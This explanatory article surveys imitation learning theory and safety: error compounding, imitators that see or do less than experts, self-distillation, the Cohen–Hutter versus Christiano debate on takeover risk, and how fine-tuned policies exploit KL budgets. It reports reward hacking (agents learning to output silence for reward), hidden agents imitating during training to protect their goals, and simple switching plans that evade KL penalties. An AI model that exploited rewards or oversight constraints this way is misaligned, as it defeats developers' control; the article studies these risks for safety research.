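The full theorem is more surprising because it covers systems in which disturbances die out by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of systems that are stable both without control and under their own demonstrator, but each demonstrator's policy would destabilize the other system. The recorded runs look identical. If the imitator is smooth and any randomness it has is the same in every state, its error over a run of H steps is at least a constant times

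min( 1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²) )

where εₙ is the error achievable on the demonstrators' own states with n demonstrations, and L and M limit how steep and how curved the policy can be. The result holds for any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns such a policy, so changing the divergence doesn't avoid it.

In simulations of this construction, regression's errors grew during a run even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell over training. A diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system settles unless something keeps pushing it the wrong way. Chunking benefits from the same stability, since the policy can't react to its own small errors until the chunk ends. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*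 (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks keep a learned policy stable when the system is stable without feedback.

This benefit disappears for systems that are unstable without control, such as a robot balancing on one leg. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that exponential error is unavoidable in the worst case for any imitator that learns only from recordings, however flexible its policy and even if it has memory. Better data can help. Ordinary behavior cloning with a smooth policy limits the error if the demonstrators' runs spread widely enough around the usual path and their policy corrects disturbances.

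## What happens when the imitator can do less, or see less, than the demonstrator?

In the examples so far, the imitator could take every action the demonstrator took, and it usually had the same view of the situation. Many real imitators can do less and see less than the demonstrator. A robot arm may be slower than a human hand, and a driver notices things that no camera records. An exact match is then impossible, so the imitator's behavior depends on which inexact match scores best under its training objective.

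### Stacking blocks too slowly

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an example in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. A person stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds on 95% of trials. On the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in nearly the same way as the person.

The most useful robot would stack the blocks slowly and fail as rarely as possible. Christiano points out that under many natural definitions of the best imitation, the robot should instead fail every time.

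A trial can end in fast success, slow success or failure. The person succeeds fast with probability 0.95, fails with probability 0.05 and never succeeds slowly. The robot never succeeds fast, so if it fails with probability f, it succeeds slowly with probability 1 − f. The table compares a robot that always fails (f = 1) with one that fails as often as the person does (f = 0.05).

| Measure | Always fails (f = 1) | Fails on 5% of trials (f = 0.05) |
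|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person get the same result in separate trials | 5% | 0.25% |
| Reverse KL | 3.0 nats | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (average of its two KL terms, so half of Ho and Ermon's scale) | 0.59 nats | 0.66 nats |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Forward KL | infinite | infinite |

Reverse KL is infinite if the robot ever succeeds slowly, because the person never does. Only f = 1 avoids this, at a cost of ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Forward KL contains the term 0.95 ln(0.95/0), so it is infinite whatever the robot does. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

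½ ( 0.95 + (1 − f) + |f − 0.05| )

This equals 0.95 for every f from 0.05 to 1, so total variation can't choose between always failing and failing on 5% of trials.

Christiano's claim also covers how hard it is to tell the robot from the person, which depends on how the judge is scored. If the score is accuracy, the two robots in the table tie, because the best judge is right 97.5% of the time about either one after seeing a single trial. But the logarithmic score used to train GAIL's discriminator gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is lowest when the robot always fails.

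Ignoring duration removes the problem. The only results are then success and failure, so a robot that fails on 5% of trials matches the person exactly and every divergence is zero. The robot that always fails still has a reverse KL of 3.0 nats. The robot's abilities haven't changed, only the description of its behavior. But the designer has to know that speed doesn't matter for this task, as it would for catching a ball, and choosing features requires the same kind of knowledge.

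A more detailed description of duration also changes the result. Suppose the person's times follow a bell curve around 3 seconds and the robot's follow one around 10 seconds, both with standard deviation σ. Slow success is now very unlikely for the person, but possible. The reverse KL between the two curves is D = 49/(2σ²) nats, and the robot that minimizes reverse KL overall fails with probability

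f = 0.05 / ( 0.05 + 0.95 e⁻ᴰ )

It still fails almost every time with σ = 1 second, and on about 44% of trials with σ = 3 seconds. Forward KL is now finite and is minimized at f = 0.05 for any σ. Forward KL was the worse choice in the tree example, where minimizing it steered the car into the trunk, but here it selects the useful robot because it penalizes giving success too little probability.

No demonstrator would choose to fail every time. The person in the example would fail ten times in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. But the person also never stacks the blocks slowly, which is what the designer wants the system to do. Christiano concludes that imitation training doesn't guarantee that the system will do only what the person would do, and that such a guarantee wouldn't be desirable. When the system can't match the person's behavior, what it does depends on how it approximates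 that behavior.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano's remedy, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is to change the demonstrations. The person does the task in a way that the machine can copy, which for the blocks means taking 10 seconds. The procedure is a game with three roles:

- Hugh, a human, must always complete the task. Within that limit, he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
- Arthur, the AI system in training, tries to make its work look like Hugh's. It has no other information about the task.
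- Eva, another AI system, looks at both pieces of work and guesses which is whose.

The game stops when one of the players is stuck. Hugh may be unable to complete the task while passing for Arthur, or Arthur may be unable to pass for Hugh. If Eva is stuck because she can't tell them apart, training has succeeded. Hugh always completes the task, and Christiano assumes that Eva can recognize failure, so Arthur must be completing it too. In the block example, Eva first learns that fast stacks are Hugh's, so Hugh slows down. Only Arthur's piles collapse, so he must stop failing before he can pass for Hugh.

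Arthur can learn only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of his and Hugh's abilities, the tasks both can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. This may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano matches Hugh to the demonstrator in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, Eva to the step that finds weights separating the demonstrator from the policies so far, and Arthur to the reinforcement learning step. Abbeel and Ng assume that reinforcement learning can find the best policy for any weights, so in their setting Arthur never lacks an ability it needs.

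Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, but the agent can't learn to. Eva may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. Without meeting halfway, an agent trained on this rule may end up with very few points, even if it could score as well as the human. Under meeting halfway, the human sees the rule, stops collecting stars and keeps playing for points, so Eva has to find another difference.

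The example depends on imperfect learning. If no policy can collect a star, every policy earns zero for that feature, so an exact version of Abbeel and Ng's loop would still close the gap in score. The danger is greater with a neural network classifier that relies on one decisive clue, or with an agent that gives up points to keep trying to reach the star.

The game is demanding for Hugh, the human player. He has to understand what Eva has learned, either through trial and error or from Eva's explanations of its judgments. He may also find it hard to act like a machine. Christiano suggests Hugh could control the machine's body through instructions such as "move to point X", so that both players' movements look alike. Playing the game for every decision would take too much labor, so Christiano proposes training Arthur once and then calling on Hugh only occasionally.

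Christiano reports no experiments with these proposals, but he observes that researchers already adapt to their systems' limits informally, by choosing tasks the systems can do and demonstrating them in ways the systems can copy.

### Doors that only the expert can tell apart

Seeing less than the demonstrator can cause trouble even when the imitator can take every action the demonstrator can. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a person who operates a machine by remote control and sees more than the machine does. He thinks this problem isn't too serious, because the machine can predict what the person would do given only the machine's own sensor readings. However, such a prediction can be accurate and still be a poor guide to action.

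*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a task called "poisoned doors". An agent faces N doors. The first is locked with a fixed code and has a reward of 1 behind it. The others open without a code. One of them, chosen at random each run, has a reward of 2 behind it, and the rest have −2. An expert who knows where the 2 is opens that door at once.

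The imitator doesn't know which door is the good one. In its view, the expert picks each unlocked door equally often, so it does the same. Its average reward is

( 2 − 2(N − 2) ) / (N − 1) = −2(N − 3)/(N − 1)

or about −0.67 with four doors. Entering the code every time would earn 1. But the expert never uses the locked door, so the demonstrations contain no example of the cautious choice.

This imitator has made no error in learning. Weihs and colleagues prove that if the imitator can represent any policy that depends only on what it observes, the best one by the usual measure is

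π(a | o) = E[ π_expert(a | s) | o ]

where o is the imitator's observation and the average runs over every state s that looks like o. This is an average of probabilities, so unlike the car that steers at the trunk, the imitator opens only doors that the expert sometimes opens. But the expert never opens a poisoned door, and with four doors the imitator does so on two runs out of three. A judge who saw only the chosen doors couldn't tell the imitator from the expert, while one who also saw what was behind them could.

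Switching from forward to reverse KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the expert chooses the good door 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time. An imitator that minimizes reverse KL, averaged over the positions of the good door, chooses the locked door about 7% of the time, compared with 1% under forward KL, but it still guesses in most runs.

Missing information can also produce dithering. In Weihs and colleagues' other example, the "lighthouse", an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. The imitator sees only nearby squares, and at every position half of the expert's advice is to go left and half is to go right, so it walks at random until it sees an end. If each end is 10 steps away and the agent sees one square ahead, the imitator averages 91 steps. A sensible searcher would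 walk one way and turn back if the goal wasn't there, which averages 19 steps.

The random walk assumes training data in which the agent's earlier moves reveal nothing about the goal. If the imitator instead learned from the expert's own runs and remembered its own moves, it could treat its first guess as evidence of where the goal is, a mistake that language models can make too.

Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse by varying how far the expert and the imitator could see. They trained 25 imitators for each pair of ranges. When both saw equally far, the imitator performed nearly as well as its range of vision allowed. Performance fell sharply when the expert could see even slightly farther than the imitator, although the largest differences in vision did not always give the worst results.

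### Knowing when not to imitate

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, uses imitation where the expert's choices are predictable from what the learner sees, and reward elsewhere. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation. In each state, it measures the KL divergence d between the expert's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's, and gives the imitation loss a weight of

w = e^(−αd)

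where α is a constant that the designer sets. The ordinary reinforcement learning loss gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. If the auxiliary policy predicts the expert perfectly, w is 1. At the four doors, it gives the expert's choice a probability of one third, so d is ln 3. With α = 4, w is then 1/81, and reward almost entirely determines which door the agent learns to choose. The code never changes, so the agent can still learn it by imitation.

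The researchers compared 15 training methods in five groups and estimated the best reward each group would reach after ten random choices of training settings.

| Training method | Reward on poisoned doors |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | −0.59 |
| Imitation combined with reinforcement learning | −0.17 |
| Methods that learn from recorded demonstrations | −0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0 |
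| ADVISOR | 1 |

Imitation alone did about as badly as the formula for four doors predicts. Reinforcement learning avoided the poison but did not find the code. Training with imitation and then reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, because the agent has to unlearn its guessing and then find the code by luck.

Weihs and colleagues designed poisoned doors to expose this problem, so it shows ADVISOR at its best. The advantage was smaller in realistic simulated homes. When the agent had to reach a given point, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When it had to find an object, ADVISOR was ahead early in training but finished slightly behind reinforcement learning, with a success rate of 29.9% compared with 31.6%. Most of the tests involved navigation. ADVISOR also needs a reward, which imitation is often meant to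 avoid.

Copying a better-informed expert sometimes works. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied simulated walking robots that learn from camera images by imitating an expert that sees the simulator's full state. They prove that the imitator's loss is small if the recent images nearly always reveal that state. They measure the remaining uncertainty about the state at each step as one minus the probability of the most likely state. For the four doors this is 2/3, which is too large for their bound to guarantee anything.

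On the walking tasks, imitation became less competitive with reinforcement learning as the researchers added noise to the robots' motors. An expert could be better to copy if it had trained with more motor noise than the final task involved. The researchers link this to the expert's smoother behavior, which makes its actions easier to predict from an uncertain view.

### Teachers that know only what the student knows

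When the teacher is a machine, its designers can restrict what it knows. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) does this automatically. It trains two encoders, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's, to give nearly the same output for observations from the same moment. Information that only the teacher has can't help the outputs match, so the encoders tend to drop it. The teacher then learns the task by reinforcement learning from its encoded observations, and the student uses the same policy with its own encoder.

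Three of the tasks are navigation games scored by success rate. In Corners, the goal is in one of four corners and only the teacher sees which. In TunnelVision, the student sees only the three squares in front of it, while the teacher sees all around it. CollectHealth has more complex observations.

| Student's training | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning of an unrestricted teacher | 24% | 12% | 28% |
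| DAgger with the same teacher | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The unrestricted teachers succeeded every time, yet students often did worse with them than with no teacher. In Corners, cloning did about as well as picking one of the four corners at random. When Mammadov and colleagues repeated the experiment with students that received the teacher's information, all the standard methods matched or approached the teacher. This is good evidence that the missing information caused the failures.

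They also checked what the restricted teacher could know. A separate network predicted the goal corner from the encoded observations correctly 25.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would. When the researchers let the teacher's reward influence the encoders, the encodings again contained private information, and the student's success rate in Corners fell to 28%. The method has no formal guarantee, and it requires a retrainable teacher and paired observations from teacher and student.

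*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) also hides private information from the teacher. *Racing the Clock* (2026) applies the idea to an expert that plans a robot's search for an object, comparing a version that knows where every object is with one that doesn't and has to search room by room. The second version demonstrates searching, which a fully informed expert never needs to do.

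### Language models that learn from a model with the answer

The same gap appears in on-policy self-distillation, a way of training language models to reason. One copy of the model, the student, works on a problem. Another copy, the teacher, has also received the correct solution. At each word of the student's attempt, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next word, and the student learns to match them. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counts more than two hundred works in this area.

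Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove a version of the averaging result for this setting. If q is the teacher's distribution, q̄ is its average over everything the student can't see, and π is the student's distribution, then

E[ KL(q || π) ] = E[ KL(q || q̄) ] + E[ KL(q̄ || π) ]

Training can reduce only the last term. The other term measures how much the teacher's choice depends on hidden information. At the four doors, this term equals ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

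Feng and colleagues also prove that a teacher can succeed every time and teach the student nothing. Suppose a correct answer is any string of T binary digits that are all the same, and the student picks each digit by coin toss. A teacher that can see the student's finished attempt copies its last digit into every position, so the teacher is always right. But the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the student wrote before it, so the teacher's advice, averaged over the possible last digits, is another coin toss. The student therefore doesn't change, and it still succeeds with probability 2¹⁻ᵀ, which is 1/512 for ten digits.

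Where the student has failed, the paper's own method trains the teacher to reach a correct answer while staying close to what the student would write. A small model trained this way averaged 48.4% on three mathematics competitions, compared with 42.8% for ordinary self-distillation.

In other experiments, the student picked up a confident style that only the teacher's knowledge justified. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a model solve mathematics problems with and without a full solution in view. Its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words such as "wait" and "maybe" without the solution, and 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words with it.

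They then trained copies of the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. The original model scored 54.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Training on responses written without the solution gave a score of 51.0%, and training on responses written with it gave 20.2%. All the training responses were correct, but those written with the solution were shorter and came from a writer who had no need to explore or check for mistakes.

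Robert and Qader warn that the AIME has only 30 questions and that scores can differ by as much as 15 points between random seeds. Kim and colleagues found a drop more than twice that large, and scores also fell on three other tests. In chemistry, however, self-distillation shortened the responses and improved the scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that confident reasoning works well when the training problems cover a narrow range, but fails when new problems require the model to detect its own errors.

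*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how much it helps the teacher to see a solution hidden from the student. When both continued partial answers in which the student had gone wrong, the teacher recovered in 77% of cases and the student in 37%. Giving the teacher an unrelated solution brought no benefit. The teacher's advantage is therefore largest where its advice depends most on what the student can't see.

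### Is pure imitation safe?

Christiano says the appeal of a mimic is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A perfect copy of a person would not plot to take over the world unless that person would. He says this doesn't hold for realistic systems, because they can't copy a person exactly in any complex domain.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends the narrower claim that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. A system that did both would imitate humans extremely poorly, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate them well.

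Most of their work consists of replies to six arguments for the opposite view, which mostly involve some part of the imitator pursuing a goal of its own:

- Good prediction may require a goal-directed process that decides what to think about, and that process might seek power to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that it would have no reason to model any effects of its choices outside the computation.
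- Acting optimally may be a simpler idea than acting as a human would, so a learner might adopt it instead. They reply that human data plainly doesn't show optimal behavior of the kind that takes over the world.
- A language model might continue a story about an AI that takes over. They reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that worked in reality, so an imitation of one couldn't either.
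- An imitator that can simulate human planning contains a planner. They reply that computing a plan is different from carrying it out.
- A hidden agent might imitate well during training to protect its own goals. They reply that training would tend to replace an agent whose only useful output is "go on imitating" with something simpler.
- A predictor might take seriously the idea that its data comes from intelligent beings who will later insert harmful errors. They reply that this explanation is needlessly complicated.

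Christiano himself proposed the last of these arguments in 2016, though only as possibly correct. He disagrees directly with Cohen and Hutter about how much probability a good predictor would assign to such a hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter hold their reply about the hidden agent less firmly than the rest, saying that it isn't decisive and that it depends on how future systems are built.

The two positions otherwise conflict less than they seem to, because Christiano rejects a much broader guarantee than the one Cohen and Hutter offer. A robot that never stacks its blocks and an agent that opens poisoned doors are both consistent with Cohen and Hutter's claim, since neither threatens humanity. Averaging over hidden information can make an imitator take an action in the wrong circumstances, but it can't create a plan that no demonstrator would ever follow.

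Cohen and Hutter disagree with Christiano mainly about how well future systems will imitate people. Cohen and Hutter's central argument assumes a system that imitates well enough for its actions to look human. Christiano expects practical systems to be stronger than people in some respects and weaker in others, so a system might be able to manipulate its user without being able to imitate them. The argument from indistinguishability gives little reassurance about such a system. Human records are also a limited guide to a system with unusual power, since nobody in them had the chance to take total control.

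They also differ on what to do when imitation falls short. Christiano considers maximizing some measure of success a sensible fallback, and the only one that researchers understand well, but he wants to repair imitation because maximization has its own dangers. Cohen and Hutter think the main danger comes from agents that plan over the long term to maximize reward, and they would regulate those agents more strictly than imitators. They also don't think that an imitator's safety carries over to an agent that maximizes reward while staying close to the imitator. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this arrangement.

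## Why can a model stay close to its imitation base and still act unlike any demonstrator?

Developers who fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning often want it to stay near its base model, which they trained only to predict human text. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

maximize E[ reward ] − λ KL(π || β)

Here π is the fine-tuned policy, β is the base model and λ sets the size of the penalty. A stricter version sets a KL budget, which caps the total KL divergence in an episode. Both versions use reverse KL, which is large when π often does things that β rarely does. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) defines the total as the sum over steps of the KL divergence between π's and β's action probabilities, averaged over runs of π.

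The penalty exists because the reward only approximates what the developers want, and a policy that maximizes it may do something they never intended. If people would never do that, a model of people should give it almost no probability, and the penalty should outweigh the reward. Cohen and colleagues object that β is only an imitation of people, so a policy can stay close to β and still act very differently from them.

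### What a KL budget allows

Suppose a behavior has probability p under the base model. A model can make that behavior certain, with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model, by acting exactly as the base model does in episodes where the behavior occurs. That divergence is ln(1/p) nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a model to always do something the base model does at least once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, episodes. A limit of 20 nats allows the same for anything the base model does at least once in about 485 million episodes.

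Even rarer behavior can fit the budget, because KL is an average over runs. Suppose a disaster has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the base model, so that making it certain would cost 100 nats. A policy that causes the disaster in 10% of runs and copies the base model in the rest costs only 9.7 nats. In general, a budget of b nats limits the probability of the disaster to

(b + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

This is a useful limit only if ln(1/p) is much larger than b.

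Limiting total variation from the base model can protect less than limiting KL divergence. Under a total variation limit of 0.05, a policy can give 5% probability to an action the base model never takes, whereas giving any probability to such an action makes reverse KL infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize expected reward gain probability, even if the base model copies the trusted people perfectly. They conclude that KL is the better choice and that the weakness is in the base model from which developers measure it.

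### Close to the imitation, far from the person

In the simplest example, a trusted coin never lands heads. A base coin that imitates it lands heads 1% of the time, and so does a fine-tuned coin.

- The forward KL from the trusted coin to its imitation is ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats.
- The reverse KL from the fine-tuned coin to the base coin is zero.
- The reverse KL from the fine-tuned coin to the trusted coin is infinite.

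Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third without being close to each other. With a budget of 4.6 nats, fine-tuning could even produce a coin that always lands heads.

Training a base model to predict its data makes the forward KL small, but it does little to remove small probabilities from things people never do. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* analyzes a cloned policy for which the calculation is easy. In a state that demonstrators visited N(s) times, with A possible actions, the clone's probabilities are

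β(a | s) = ( N(s, a) + 1 ) / ( N(s) + A )

Suppose there are ten actions and the demonstrators always took the same one. The table shows the clone's probability of taking any one of the other nine, and how far a model must move from the clone to take that action every time.

| Recorded visits to the state | Probability of an action nobody took | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/10 | 2.3 nats |
| 990 | 1/1,000 | 6.9 nats |
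| 9,990 | 1/10,000 | 9.2 nats |

Training the clone on ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats to the penalty for acting unlike the demonstrators. In a state that no demonstrator reached, the penalty is small for every action. This isn't a mistake in the clone, because the data contain no evidence of what a demonstrator would do there, so no action can be ruled out.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* nevertheless proves that a penalty for departing from such a clone helps. The number of trials an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and that the agent either observes the true reward or can estimate it from people's preferences. Cohen and colleagues instead consider a reward whose errors matter most near its maximum. The same freedom in unfamiliar states lets an agent improve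 on the demonstrator in the first setting and exploit the reward in the second.

### The cost of switching to a simple plan

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem replaces the counting clone with an ideal learner, Solomonoff induction, which is a form of Bayesian prediction that combines every computable way of predicting a sequence. Each predictor starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits, so simpler predictors count for more. Each weight is then multiplied by the probability the predictor assigned to the data observed so far. Let ξ be the resulting mixture after it has observed trusted people for some time.

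The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before, such as the agent's first chance to send an email to a particular office. When E happens, there is a policy that earns more than v, for any v below the best achievable value, and whose KL divergence from ξ over the rest of the episode is at most Δ bits, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h)) + d

K stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something. The terms are:

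- K(U), for the utility function U that the agent maximizes. If U just adds up rewards, this is very short.
- K(E), for recognizing the event.
- K(v ξ(h)), for the target v multiplied by the probability that ξ gave to the history so far, h. The program needs this number to know when it has found a good enough policy. Since v is free, one can choose it to make the product simple, perhaps at some cost in reward.
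- d, a constant for the code that searches for a policy and performs the switch.

One bit is ln 2, or 0.69, nats. The printed theorem gives a bound about twice as large, but the proof supports this one.

The proof constructs a second version of every predictor. The new version runs the original program until E happens and then runs a search for a policy worth more than v. This takes at most Δ extra bits, so the new version's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Until E happens, both versions make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between their weights. When E happens, the switching versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. For any later sequence of actions,

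ξ(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) π(actions)

where π is the policy that the search finds. The logarithm of π/ξ is therefore never more than Δ ln 2, and neither is its average, the KL divergence. The episode can be of any length, because the policy incurs the cost of the switch only once.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps by using up simple events, since each can be new only once, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The event can simply be reaching a certain timestep, because there is always a later one with a short description. An agent can imitate ξ exactly until then and save all its allowed divergence for the switch.

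The theorem is about Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and a real network may not represent a switching version of everything it can predict. The proof shows that a high-reward policy fits within the budget, but a training algorithm still has to find it. Cohen and colleagues also assume that such a policy would be dangerous, based on other work on agents that maximize an imperfect reward.

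The constant could also be large in practice. If the extra code took 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text), the switch would require up to 693 nats, far more than a limit of 20. But developers often set a penalty per token (a word or part of a word) instead of a total, so the permitted total grows with the length of the episode while the amount the switch requires stays the same. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, a policy reaches 693 nats in about 7,000 tokens.

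### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was then close to the state of the art. In a written conversation between a teacher and a student, the agent wrote the teacher's turns and the Mixtral base model wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the agent's base policy. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

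Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, without success. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built the limit into the policy network. For each token, the network outputs the fraction of the remaining budget to use and mixes its own probabilities with Mixtral's accordingly. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the four because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

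The agents with a 20-nat budget learned to say nothing. An empty turn from the teacher led to an empty reply from the student, which the scoring model rated as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many of them fit into an episode, and the agents switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A 10-nat budget was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the agent used almost all of it to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

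Most of the spending came in the first few turns. A language model predicts text from the text so far, so after several empty turns it expects another. Suppose the base model gives the first empty turn a probability of 1/100, the second 1/10, the third 1/2 and each later one 0.99. Fifty empty turns then cost

4.6 + 2.3 + 0.7 + 47 × 0.01 = 8.1 nats

A real teacher, by contrast, might have a 1/100 chance of saying nothing at every turn, whatever happened before. Measured against that teacher, the same fifty turns would come to 230 nats. The numbers are invented, but they show how a base model can assign the right probability to the first step and far too high a probability to continuing the pattern.

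Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two named, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

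They also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, the 10-nat agents left about the same share of turns empty, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total KL divergence rather than the amount per token.

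If the agents were within 10 nats of the human conversations behind Mixtral's training, a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence would have to appear in at least about one in 22,000 (e¹⁰) of those conversations. Cohen and colleagues find this implausible, so they infer that the agent is within 10 nats of the base model but more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data. However, nobody counted the conversations. The calculation also assumes an agent that is silent every time, and the 10-nat agents were only partly silent, so the inference is less secure for them. If an agent fell silent in only half of its episodes, the same inference would require that people do so less than once in about two billion conversations.

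The experiment supports the claims that an imitator leaves some probability on simple behavior that people don't show, and that reinforcement learning can find and amplify it. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple *because* they are nearly optimal. Silence is simple whatever the reward, and it happened to earn high reward here. The agents also didn't have to recognize a new event and search for a plan, as the theorem's policy does. Cohen and colleagues judged the systems of the time too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

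### Using the lowest plausible probability

Their proposed repair changes the base policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator that acts only when all the plausible models of the demonstrator agree that it might. It works as follows:

1. Rank the models of the demonstrator by their current weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designer sets.
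3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose.

For the coin that never lands heads, suppose two models remain, "never heads" and "heads 1% of the time". The lowest probability that either model gives is 0 for heads and 0.99 for tails, so the imitator asks for help 1% of the time and never produces heads on its own.

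If the true demonstrator is among the remaining models, the imitator's probability for each action can't be higher than the demonstrator's. Any policy π then satisfies

KL(π || imitator) ≥ KL(π || demonstrator)

A policy that stays within a budget measured from this imitator therefore also stays within the same budget measured from the demonstrator. Ordinary imitation can't ensure this, as the coin example showed. The policy also can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. If α is less than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

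Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved that requests for help become rarer. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is finite. This bound still permits an unlimited number of requests. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop asking.

They illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations it had to make. In 20 runs, no client left. The theorem's guarantee for the same example is far weaker. The bound on the sum of cubes is

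|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of actions and w is the true model's starting weight. With 17 actions, α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, this is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The simulation is thus better evidence than the bound that such an imitator can be practical, but it is a very small problem and the list of models contained the exact truth.

That last condition is hard to meet for people, since no program on the list will match a person exactly. A designer also has to guess w to choose α. A small α keeps more models on the list, which makes the system safer but leads to more requests for help. The full method requires too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.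 They also accept that the repair limits how far a system can surpass people, since it blocks good actions that people might never take as well as bad ones.

### Quantilizers and the problem of many steps

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit on optimization. A quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the top share q of it, ranked by expected utility, whereas a maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility. According to *When to use quantilization*, one reason to trust human actions as the base is that people may forget to penalize some failures in a reward function but are unlikely to forget mistakes they often make themselves.

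Choosing from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as before. The expected harm from anything the utility function overlooks is therefore at most ten times what it is under the base distribution, or a hundred times if choosing from the top hundredth. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves more expected utility.

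A quantilizer that uses the top tenth has a KL divergence of at most ln 10, or 2.3, nats from its base. It gives stronger protection than a KL budget of that size because it stops any action from becoming more than ten times as likely, while the budget limits only an average. The probability of the disaster could rise only from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is still negligible.

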